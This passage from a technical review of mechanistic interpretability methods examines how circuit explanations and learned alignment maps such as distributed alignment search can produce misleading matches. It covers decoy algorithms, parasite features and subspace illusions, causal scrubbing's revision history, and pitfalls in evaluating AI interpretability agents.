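Single removals rule out the first two accounts. The other two give the same output under all of these removals, but recording y's activation distinguishes them. Structural equation modellers can rarely make such a recording, because they often cannot measure the intermediate causes directly.

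### When two interpretations are the same

Listing rival algorithms requires a rule for when two algorithms count as different. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR formulas that differ only in their labels would then count as one algorithm, if alignment maps are allowed to swap true and false. A sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm would still count as different, even if they always gave the same answers.

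Nobody can collect every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, without having to know the algorithm.

1. Make two variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.
2. Take one variant of the first network and check whether its internal states are closer to those of its sibling or to those of a variant of the second network. States are close if a linear transformation turns one set into the other with little error.
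3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with new variants.

If both networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of comparisons in which the sibling is closer. It is 1 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.2 when p is 0.9, and is 0 when the sibling is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

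On the Mary-and-John sentences, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. But models from one family also share training data and design, which could make their internal states similar regardless of the algorithm. The hand-written algorithms are better evidence because their variants included different architectures.

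The procedure also needs a circuit to start from, since step 1 alters whatever the circuit leaves out. If several circuits pass the test, a component left out of one may be essential to another, so Sun and Toneva's estimate cannot by itself resolve disagreement about the circuit. The definition also depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows. If any map is allowed, almost any algorithm can match, and the definition rules out almost nothing.

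### Whether a unique explanation is the goal

Researchers who write of "the circuit" for a task usually assume that there is only one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trace this assumption through the literature and suggest that researchers who want to keep it adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because that could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node. They also mention that classical mechanics has two standard formulations, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions, so researchers may not be able to expect a unique explanation.

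Another position is that the right answer is a class of equivalent circuits. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid realisations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state, for every claim, the quantity of interest, the interventions allowed, and the class of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as going beyond what the method had established, for example by referring to "the circuit" after a patching experiment.

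Pragmatists ask only whether an explanation helps predict or control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours this view, though it still calls for testing explanations against alternatives. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task justifies confidence in an explanation on another task only if it rules out explanations that would pass the first and fail the second. They also argue that different uses require different degrees of precision. Features that mix the real ones can be good enough for classifying inputs by a concept, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from the rest.

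The redundant unit supports their objection. A circuit with x alone predicts the output perfectly, but a safety team that cut x to disable the behaviour would fail, because y would still produce it. Although any one member of the class is enough for prediction, the team would have to cut every sufficient route to prevent the behaviour. The unit also suggests that the first two positions are closer than they sound. It has no unique smallest circuit, but "either input is enough" is a single correct description that implies the whole class.

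### Finding rivals and choosing between them

Structural equation modellers can generate equivalent models with the replacing rule. Circuit researchers have no comparable rule for a large network, so they have to search for rival circuits. Chen and colleagues' penalty on reused edges is a practical way to do this. Papers that publish a circuit should also report the most different circuit such a search can find at a similar size and faithfulness, along with the prompts and replacement values for which the two are equivalent. Failure to find a rival is only weak evidence that a circuit is unique, because it depends on how hard the researcher looked.

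Repeating the search is instead meant to separate stable edges from accidents of one run. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping the edges that most runs select. In their experiments this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Repeating ACDC takes a lot of computation, as their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

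A majority vote can also discard a necessary step when many edges can substitute for one another. Suppose a circuit needs one of several equivalent edges, and each of three runs picks one at random. With two edges to choose from, one always gets a majority. With three, all the runs pick different edges 22% of the time, so the vote keeps none of them and the circuit breaks. With ten, this happens 72% of the time. Researchers should therefore test the combined circuit again and look for groups of edges that seldom occur together although every run includes one of them. They should report the edges in such a group as alternatives, because voting on each edge separately does not capture that relationship.

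Once there are rival explanations, the most useful experiment is one for which they predict different results. The same is true in structural equation modelling, but in a network the experiment usually takes only a few more runs. For the two GPT-2 circuits, a researcher could leave the 96 shared edges intact and remove only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit. If the second circuit is enough when the rest of the network is running, accuracy should stay high. If accuracy still falls to chance, the second circuit works only in isolation, and the network can't use it in place of the first.

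## How a learned alignment map can create the match it reports

Méloux and colleagues could check candidate alignment maps one by one in small XOR networks. A language model has far too many candidates for that, so researchers learn the map with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may then mean that the network implements the algorithm, or only that the search found an effective way to steer the network.

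### Learning a rotation

The Mary-and-John sentences can illustrate how DAS works. The algorithm in this example has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person.

1. Choose a layer, a word position, and the number of dimensions to swap, k.
2. Start with a random rotation R. The layer's state is a list of numbers, and R turns it into an equally long list without changing lengths or angles.
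3. Run the network on a base sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and on a source sentence, "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Alice gave a drink to".
4. Overwrite the first k numbers of the base's rotated state with the source's, undo the rotation, and let the later layers finish.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It takes the value "first" from the source sentence, so for the names Mary and John it now answers John.
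6. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives this answer a higher probability. Repeat with many pairs of sentences while the network's weights stay frozen.
7. Compute IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

Boundless DAS, a 2023 extension by Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, learns k along with R.

In the earlier test on a network that adds three numbers, the researcher specified the units L in advance, and the swap could fail. DAS starts with swaps that fail and trains the alignment map to make them succeed. Step 7 checks whether the map also works on other pairs, but not whether the network uses those k dimensions for that variable when nobody intervenes.

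### Fitting propensity

Structural equation modellers face a similar problem. BIC and the single-sample index penalise a model for its number of free parameters, but Kristopher Preacher argued in 2006 that this number is an incomplete measure of flexibility. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many patterns of data they can fit. Preacher called this capacity "fitting propensity" and estimated it by fitting models to random data.

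Two of the three-variable graphs show the effect on a small scale. X → Y → Z and X → Y ← Z both have five free parameters. Suppose we draw tables of three correlations at random, with every possible table equally likely. With 201 people, X → Y → Z passes the chi-square test on 13.8% of the tables and X → Y ← Z on 17.5%. The second graph passes more often because it only requires the correlation between X and Z to be near zero, which is more common than the match between three correlations that the first graph requires. In larger models the gap can be much wider, and some models fit almost any data.

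IIA does not even penalize the number of parameters. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has a state of 4,096 numbers at each layer and word position, so a rotation that swaps one dimension has 4,095 adjustable parameters. To interpret a map's score, a researcher needs to know how high the same kind of map would score if the network did not implement the algorithm.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

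For maps of unlimited complexity, the answer is 100%. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some alignment map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
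- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but seems to hold in practice. The fifth is necessary because applying the map and then undoing it, without a swap in between, leaves the state unchanged, so the network and the algorithm must already agree.

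The map can work like a lookup table. Suppose a variable should be 0 on input A and 1 on input B. The map gives A's state the coordinates (0, a) and B's state the coordinates (1, b), where a and b only identify the inputs.

| Coordinates | Where they come from | State that the map returns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, a) | Input A without a swap | A's own state |
| (1, b) | Input B without a swap | B's own state |
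| (1, a) | B's value swapped into A | Any state that gives the output predicted for this swap |
| (0, b) | A's value swapped into B | Any state that gives the output predicted for this swap |

Neither input produces the last two sets of coordinates, so the map can send them wherever the algorithm requires. The match is perfect even if nothing in the network represents the variable.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of states as well as rotate it. They first tried this on a small network with three layers of 16 units. That network takes four short lists of numbers and must determine whether the statements "list 1 equals list 2" and "list 3 equals list 4" are both true or both false. The hypothesised algorithm computes the two equalities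 separately and then compares them.

In the trained network, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, so a researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the two equalities are easiest to find early on. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. They also reached an IIA above 80% when the network's weights were random, although guessing would give about 50%.

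The training did not always succeed. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that first copies list 1. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the network's states seemed to contain the list.

Language models gave more extreme results. On the Mary-and-John task, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest sizes cannot do the task even after training. Random networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, but IIA counts only runs with a swap, so a network's failure on ordinary sentences does not lower its score.

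Sutter and colleagues measured all these scores on held-out data. For the language models, no test sentence had appeared in the training set, which is normally a safeguard against overfitting. But the sentences were split at random, and the same names occurred in both sets. When the two sets had different names, even the non-linear maps could no longer match the random 410-million-parameter model, a failure that the first split had missed. The non-linear maps still matched the trained model perfectly, and linear maps matched it fairly well.

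### The case for linear maps and for generalisation

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, on the view that networks store most concepts as directions in their states. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the Mary-and-John task, the IIA of linear maps rose at roughly the same pace as the model's accuracy, whereas the largest non-linear map scored near 100% from the start.

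They also trained small networks to use one of two algorithms for the same logical task, then tested both algorithms on each network. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored perfectly in the layer where training had placed it, while the other scored about 65% or 75%, depending on the network. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly. These results favour linear maps, but they also show that an algorithm the network was not trained to use can score about 75% with a linear map. A researcher who had tested only that algorithm might have taken the score as partial support for it.

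Networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a map restricted to be linear can miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general rule for how complex a map should be. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation.

The other reply is to ask how far the map generalises. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a philosophical account of what it takes for a system to implement a computation, and argue that this question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The result with new names fits their view. A lookup table for one set of names does not cover others, so a map that works on new names must rely on something that the network's states have in common across names. However, this common feature may be unrelated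 to how the network computes its answer.

### Joining two unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that even a linear map that generalises can create a match. For a swap of one dimension, any invertible linear map has the same effect:

new state = base state + [r · (source state − base state)] × w

The map measures the difference between the two states along a direction r and moves the base state along a direction w. These directions are the same for a rotation but can differ for a general linear map, which roughly doubles the number of adjustable quantities.

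A learned alignment map can join two directions that the network does not connect, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

Their main example is the carry in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry from the ones to the tens, whereas 18 + 11 = 29 has none. If a researcher replaces only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the hypothesised algorithm outputs 81.

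Suppose a layer's state along one direction is 0.2 when there is a carry and −0.2 when there is none, but the later layers ignore this direction. Moving the state by 1 along a second direction adds 10 to the answer. The map can take the difference between two inputs along the first direction and move the state by 2.5 times that difference along the second. Swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 then moves the state by −0.4 × 2.5 = −1, and the answer falls from 91 to 81. Swapping a carry into a sum without one adds 10, and swapping between two sums with the same carry changes nothing. Every swap gives the same answer as the algorithm, even though the network never uses the first direction to compute the answer.

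A rotation cannot amplify the difference in this way. If r and w are both the direction halfway between the steering direction and the direction that separates the inputs, a difference of 0.4 moves the state by only 0.2 along the steering direction, which changes the answer by 2. Rotations can still produce parasite features, but only if the inputs are far enough apart along the direction that separates them. Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each kind of map, with stricter conditions for rotations.

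In the MIB benchmark, rotations had failed to locate the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues then used a rotation followed by a linear change in just two of the rotated dimensions. This map controlled the tens digit well on held-out sums. On its own, that result might suggest that the carry was already there and that rotations were too restrictive to find it.

Three further tests make this reading doubtful.

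- They removed the two-dimensional subspace from the layer and let the model add as usual. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.
- They trained the same kind of map on false algorithms, in which the carry is worth some number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Each one matched at least 96.6% of the time.
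- They moved the state to many points in the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, the number of a sentence's subject, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

The removal test is strong evidence that the model can add without this subspace, but it doesn't show that the intact model leaves the subspace unused, because other components may compensate for its removal, as McGrath and colleagues found. The fall to 98.8% is also somewhat larger than the variation among random subspaces would suggest. The test with false algorithms is more informative. No sensible method of addition makes a carry worth 3, so if a map can match that as well, its match with 10 is no evidence that the model uses the carry. The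 model may still have a carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues note that it might store one non-linearly.

Parasite features can also pass a test on new words. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to classify short reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the topic, entertainment or food, control the answer in place of the adjectives. All the test nouns and adjectives were new. Swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the label predicted by the false algorithm by 37 on average. The model's states separate entertainment from food for new nouns as well as old ones, so the parasite feature also works on new nouns. Testing on new words can therefore expose a lookup table, but not a false link between two directions that are both real.

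The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues give no exact test for that. In the review experiment, common sense is enough to decide. For the carry, where the hypothesis is plausible, the case depends on combining the three tests.

### Parts that change the output more than the whole

A learned direction can also be related to the right variable and still make the network appear to use that variable more than it does. The simplest check is to copy the source's entire state at the same place, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls whole-state patching. This involves no training, so its effect depends only on what the network itself computed there.

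One might expect part of a state to have at most the effect of the whole. But suppose the source's state differs from the base's by 1 in its first number and by 0 in its second. The output rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and by 3 for each unit of the second. A learned direction that lies halfway between the two gives this result:

| What the researcher copies | Movement of the state | Change in the output |
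|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the learned direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |
| The rest of the state | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |

The part has twice the effect of the whole because it changes the second number, on which the two inputs agree. Copying the rest as well would undo that change. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole if the output changes roughly in proportion to the state. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

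DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS on the last state before the output in fourteen language models. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

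They also examined 18,221 places inside six smaller models, each a region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. In one film review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying only the learned direction had 86%. When the researchers held all later attention patterns fixed from the base run, the learned direction's effect fell to about 9%, so most of it came from a change in attention.

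At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Still, a diagram of DAS scores would suggest that the network uses the variable at places that apparently pass nothing on.

On Mary-and-John sentences with held-out templates, DAS still exceeded the full effect of the input in all 13 cases tested. Changing the training loss mostly removed this excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to reproduce but not exceed the effect of replacing the input, its effect at the last state was typically within 3% of that target. Inside the network, the learned direction still overshot when the target was the full effect of the input, so the target had to be the effect of patching the whole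 state at the same place.

The excess shows up in IIA only some of the time, because IIA measures only whether the predicted answer ranks first. If DAS and whole-state patching both succeed on every pair, both score 100%, however far each moves the output. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places with an excess, DAS also had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching, with medians of 33% and 16%. A researcher who compared only these scores might conclude that DAS had isolated the variable more cleanly.

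This affects how benchmarks rank methods. CausalGym, which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts introduced in 2024, scores methods by how strongly their swaps change the output on 29 grammatical tasks. The published scores of DAS are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an indexing error in the released code that affects 19 of the tasks, but DAS still scored higher on the other ten at every model size. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which subtracts a method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels and so in effect corrects for fitting propensity. But on the median task, DAS was more selective than whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models.

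Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when the algorithm predicts that the patched base run will give the source's answer. In the carry experiment, copying the whole final state from 18 + 11 would change the answer to 29, while the algorithm predicts 81. To use whole-state patching as a reference, the researcher would first have to find pairs of inputs that differ in the variable and in little else.

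### The dispute over subspace illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already warned that patching a subspace can produce an illusion. The learned direction may combine a disconnected direction, which separates the inputs but does not affect the output, with a dormant one, which affects the output but does not vary between the inputs. This happens in the example above if the first number no longer affects the output. Copying the whole state then has an effect of 0, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 1.5.

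Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that such an effect need not be an illusion. Later layers ignore some directions in a state, and a network's real representation of a concept may lie partly along them. Finding that a learned direction has a disconnected component therefore does not prove that it is spurious. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

Patching the whole state makes part of this dispute measurable. On the Mary-and-John task, swapping a direction in an MLP layer that Makelov and colleagues considered illusory reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, copying the layer's whole output gave −8% on the same scale, so the network itself did not produce the reduction there. But a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. In their toy model, the illusory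 direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. An effect larger than the whole state's is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an illusion of this kind.

Sutter and colleagues base the argument on unrelated directions rather than dormant ones. In a parasite feature, both directions can be active in ordinary use, and the later layers may use both for different purposes. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. Their argument answers the reply about ignored directions, but only where there are good grounds for calling the two concepts unrelated.

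Makelov and colleagues make the stronger argument about how a network normally computes its answers. If copying everything the network computed at one location does not change the output, but copying part of it does, the effect shows what someone can make the network do. Wu and colleagues are right that such an effect may reveal something real about the network's structure, and it may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model.

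### Choosing limits for the map

A rotation is a sensible starting point because it cannot read a signal along one direction and write an amplified version along another, but it can still create the match it reports. In GPT-2 Medium, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the gender of a subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. At its best layer, a rotation raised the odds of the verb form required by this false rule about twelvefold, slightly more than the more flexible map did.

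Any kind of map therefore needs a measure of its fitting propensity. The false values of the carry suggest measuring this directly by training the same map, at the same place and on the same number of pairs, to match several algorithms that the network almost certainly does not use. Studies should then report how far the real hypothesis outscores these decoys. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, the margin would be close to zero. The decoys should resemble the hypothesis, since a map might fail on an arbitrary rule only because that rule is more complicated. Training the extra maps takes modest compute, as one map on one layer of this model took 95 minutes on a single graphics processor. Random networks are another control, but they cannot replace decoys here because a parasite feature depends on directions that exist in a trained network.

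Training a map to reproduce the effect of whole-state patching prevents exaggeration, but it also forces the size of the learned effect to agree with the reference, so that agreement is no longer evidence for the map. The evidence has to come from something the training did not target, such as new types of input or the effect of removing the subspace.

A bad map is also more likely to fail when the test requires a precise prediction. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Boundless DAS to look for carries in two versions of the language model Olmo-3-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all its training. The two sums in each pair had opposite carries into one column, and changing that carry should have altered only one digit of the answer. A swap counted as a success only if the complete answer was right.

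On 64 held-out pairs, the swaps succeeded once (1.6%) in the first version and eight times (12.5%) in the second, although simple linear classifiers could decode the carries from the states of both versions. Dalton notes that the model may represent carries non-linearly or spread them over many places, or that the search may have been in the wrong place or the training may have gone badly. A more flexible map might raise the score, but in Llama-3.1-8B such a map made a carry worth 3 almost as easily as it made one worth 10, so a higher score would mean little without decoys for comparison.

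## Revising the hypothesised algorithm after a poor fit

A low IIA may result from a wrong algorithm rather than a poor alignment map. In that case, the researcher can revise the algorithm until it fits the network better. This is the closest equivalent in interpretability to respecifying a structural equation model, because both change the causal graph and leave the system it describes fixed.

### Causal scrubbing

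In 2022 an AI safety group published a test that researchers could run after every such revision, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher draws a small graph of the supposed computation and states which part of the network corresponds to each node. Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third is irrelevant. Two kinds of replacement should then do no harm:

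- A's activation can come from any other input on which its check has the same result. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other.
- Anything that the graph leaves out can come from an input chosen at random.

A program works back from the output, picks a random replacement wherever the hypothesis allows one, and makes all the replacements in the same run. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should change nothing that matters, whereas an interchange intervention should often change the output in the way the algorithm predicts. A vague hypothesis allows few replacements, so it passes the test easily.

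### Five revisions of one hypothesis

The same group's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* is an unusually full record of a specification search. The network had two layers of eight attention heads, and the researchers wanted to explain two heads in the second layer that continue repeated text. The network splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head attends to "ley", the piece that followed it last time, and copies it.

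An induction head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query is the current token and the value is the token to copy. The key comes from a single first-layer head that records which token came just before each position.

Replacing the two heads' outputs with those from unrelated text raised the network's loss, its average prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this rise that it avoids, so a score of 35% means a loss of about 0.194. The researchers scrubbed queries, keys and values separately and then together.

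| Hypothesis | Reason for the change | Query | Key | Value | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention | Many heads attend partly to the current position | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three positions | The heads may match more than one piece of text | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
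| 3. Four first-layer heads run unaltered for queries and keys | Three of them attend to earlier copies of the current piece, and the fourth does not always look one place back | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current piece; otherwise as in 2 | Revision 3 explained too little | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. The fourth head has a typical and an atypical attention pattern | It behaves differently near quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

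In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. The three separate scores therefore reflected separate faults, unlike many modification indices, and the lowest score was a good guide to what needed work.

The first three revisions let more information reach the heads, much as freeing a parameter loosens a structural equation model, so some improvement was expected. Revision 4 made the claim more specific but lowered the score by five points. The researchers had to judge whether the added specificity justified the lower score, because this score, like faithfulness and IIA, includes no penalty for vagueness.

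The researchers mention trying other sets of positions before they settled on the last three, but they don't say how many. They also used the same validation text throughout, and took the replacements for each prediction from the same partner sequence every time. This makes two hypotheses easier to compare, but it also means that the final 89% was not measured on fresh data. Chance is unlikely to explain the jumps from 35% to 62% and 76%. The last three percentage points are more doubtful, because they amount to 0.0016 in loss and depend on a list of exceptions that the researchers compiled from cases where the head did not behave as expected.

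Even a score confirmed on new text would be hard to interpret. The group also studied a network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and its most detailed hypothesis about that network scored 72%. Yet the loss under that hypothesis was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 that would result from giving every string the same 26% probability of being balanced. The hypothesis scored well because a score of zero was defined as the loss with shuffled labels, which is very large for a very confident network. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

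Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that its negative results had led the group to abandon interpretability research within months. In another comment on the post, an author admitted having been wrong to think they knew what the percentages meant. The same author proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging them by another test, such as whether they help someone construct inputs that fool the network.

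### Different algorithms for different inputs

A later approach is to keep several imperfect algorithms and decide which inputs each one covers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) start by asking whether an algorithm is mostly right or entirely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could locate each number separately in the early layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, it found a partial match for every sum of two of the numbers and a full match for none. One explanation is that, at a given layer, the network is further along with some addition problems than with others.

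To combine algorithms, a program first records which pairs of inputs each candidate gets right when either input supplies the swapped value. It then does the following:

1. For each candidate, collect as many inputs as possible while IIA among them stays above a chosen threshold.
2. Assign the largest such group to its candidate and remove those inputs.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs. Any that no candidate can cover go to a trivial algorithm, which has only the final answer as its inner variable and so explains nothing.

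Coverage is the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm explains. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". With IIA fixed at 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. Combining algorithms also raised coverage in the addition task at high IIA thresholds, but not at 80%, where each algorithm alone already covered every input.

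Coverage rises by more than the share of predictions tested, because the program computes IIA only on pairs of inputs in the same group. Suppose one algorithm covers 32 of the 64 inputs and a second covers another 16. Adding the second raises coverage from 50% to 75%, but raises the share of all pairs that lie within a group from 25% to 31%.

### Splitting the inputs into well and badly explained groups

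Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar split to find out what is wrong with an algorithm. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Their clearest example is a network that determines whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. They began with a deliberately crude algorithm whose only inner variable was the final answer. At one place in the network, the algorithm's IIA was about 78%. The inputs there split into two groups according to whether "A and B" was true. Swaps usually succeeded within each group but often failed between them.

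This would be expected if that place held only C. A swap would then give the wrong answer only if C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. Each comparison is true half the time, so this happens in ½ × ⅜, or 19%, of swaps, giving an expected IIA of 81%. Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a separate variable and, using DAS, found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. A second round separated A from B, which turned the crude algorithm into the full one. The evidence favoured this algorithm over the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

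They also studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B finds a fact in a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". They hypothesised that the model stores the position of the relevant statement, but only 24% of pairs were linked. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three positions and the last, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by hand. Among new inputs selected by position, 81% of pairs were linked and IIA was 90%. A classifier that used features of the network's internal state raised these figures to 97% and 98%.

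The 24% is the share of pairs that are linked, and a link requires two successful swaps, so it can't be compared directly with the 90% IIA. If swaps in the two directions succeed independently, an IIA of 90% implies that 81% of pairs are linked, exactly as observed, and 24% linked implies an IIA of about 49%. IIA therefore improved from roughly 49% to 90%, for four positions out of ten.

### Choosing inputs after seeing the results

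Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts the result for 70 of 100 pairs of inputs. If the researcher discards the 30 failures, IIA on the remaining pairs is 100%, but the algorithm's chance of being right about the next pair is still 70%.

Selecting a group of inputs is stricter than selecting pairs because every pair within the group has to succeed, but such groups can also arise by chance. If 30% of the pairs among 100 inputs fail at random, the largest group without any failures usually has about 15 inputs, which may have nothing else in common.

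A group can also score well because the test is trivial for its members. Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, but after the split it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and about the same among Spanish-speaking ones. However, when both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts "English" with or without a swap, so a swap that did nothing would score 100%. They rightly take the split as evidence that the learned subspace does not represent language in general.

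A group's IIA therefore has to be compared with the score without any intervention. In the list task, that score would be about 25% if the four positions were equally common, so an IIA of 90% is informative.

For a gain to count, the researcher has to fix the algorithm for each group, the alignment map, and a rule for assigning unseen inputs to groups before the final test. The rule, for example "the first three positions or the last", must not use the results of an input's swaps. In the example with 70 successes, suppose a rule selects half of all new inputs. If 95% of swaps among them succeed, the rule has identified a real difference, but if 70% succeed, it only reflects chance features of the original sample.

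The share of inputs admitted has to appear beside the IIA, because a stricter rule can raise IIA just by admitting fewer inputs. This matters when comparing the two classifiers in the list task. The classifier based on internal features may be more accurate, but a reader can understand and check the one based on position.

Redwood's researchers had a rule of this kind for choosing which text to score. They scored only predictions that followed certain pieces of text, which they chose by comparing two simple predictors across the whole corpus. The choice did not depend on how well the network did on any particular prediction. Scoring all the text gave lower results, so the 89% applies only to the selected part.

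Each group in Pîslar and colleagues' work is a list of inputs that the program chose based on their swap results. Such a list can describe a small task completely, but without a rule it gives no prediction for unlisted inputs.

### AI agents that propose and revise hypotheses

In 2026 several teams had AI agents carry out the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising hypotheses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it what each component did. In every round, the agent listed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, which implies roughly 14 to 23 hypotheses for each, counting repeats.

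The agent decided when to stop. Another language model compared its final description with those that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Haklay and colleagues also found that Claude could recite the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, down to individual heads, so agreement with the literature is poor evidence that the experiments supported the final hypothesis. Some published descriptions were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous word piece, but it attended most strongly to that piece in only 42% of 150 examples.

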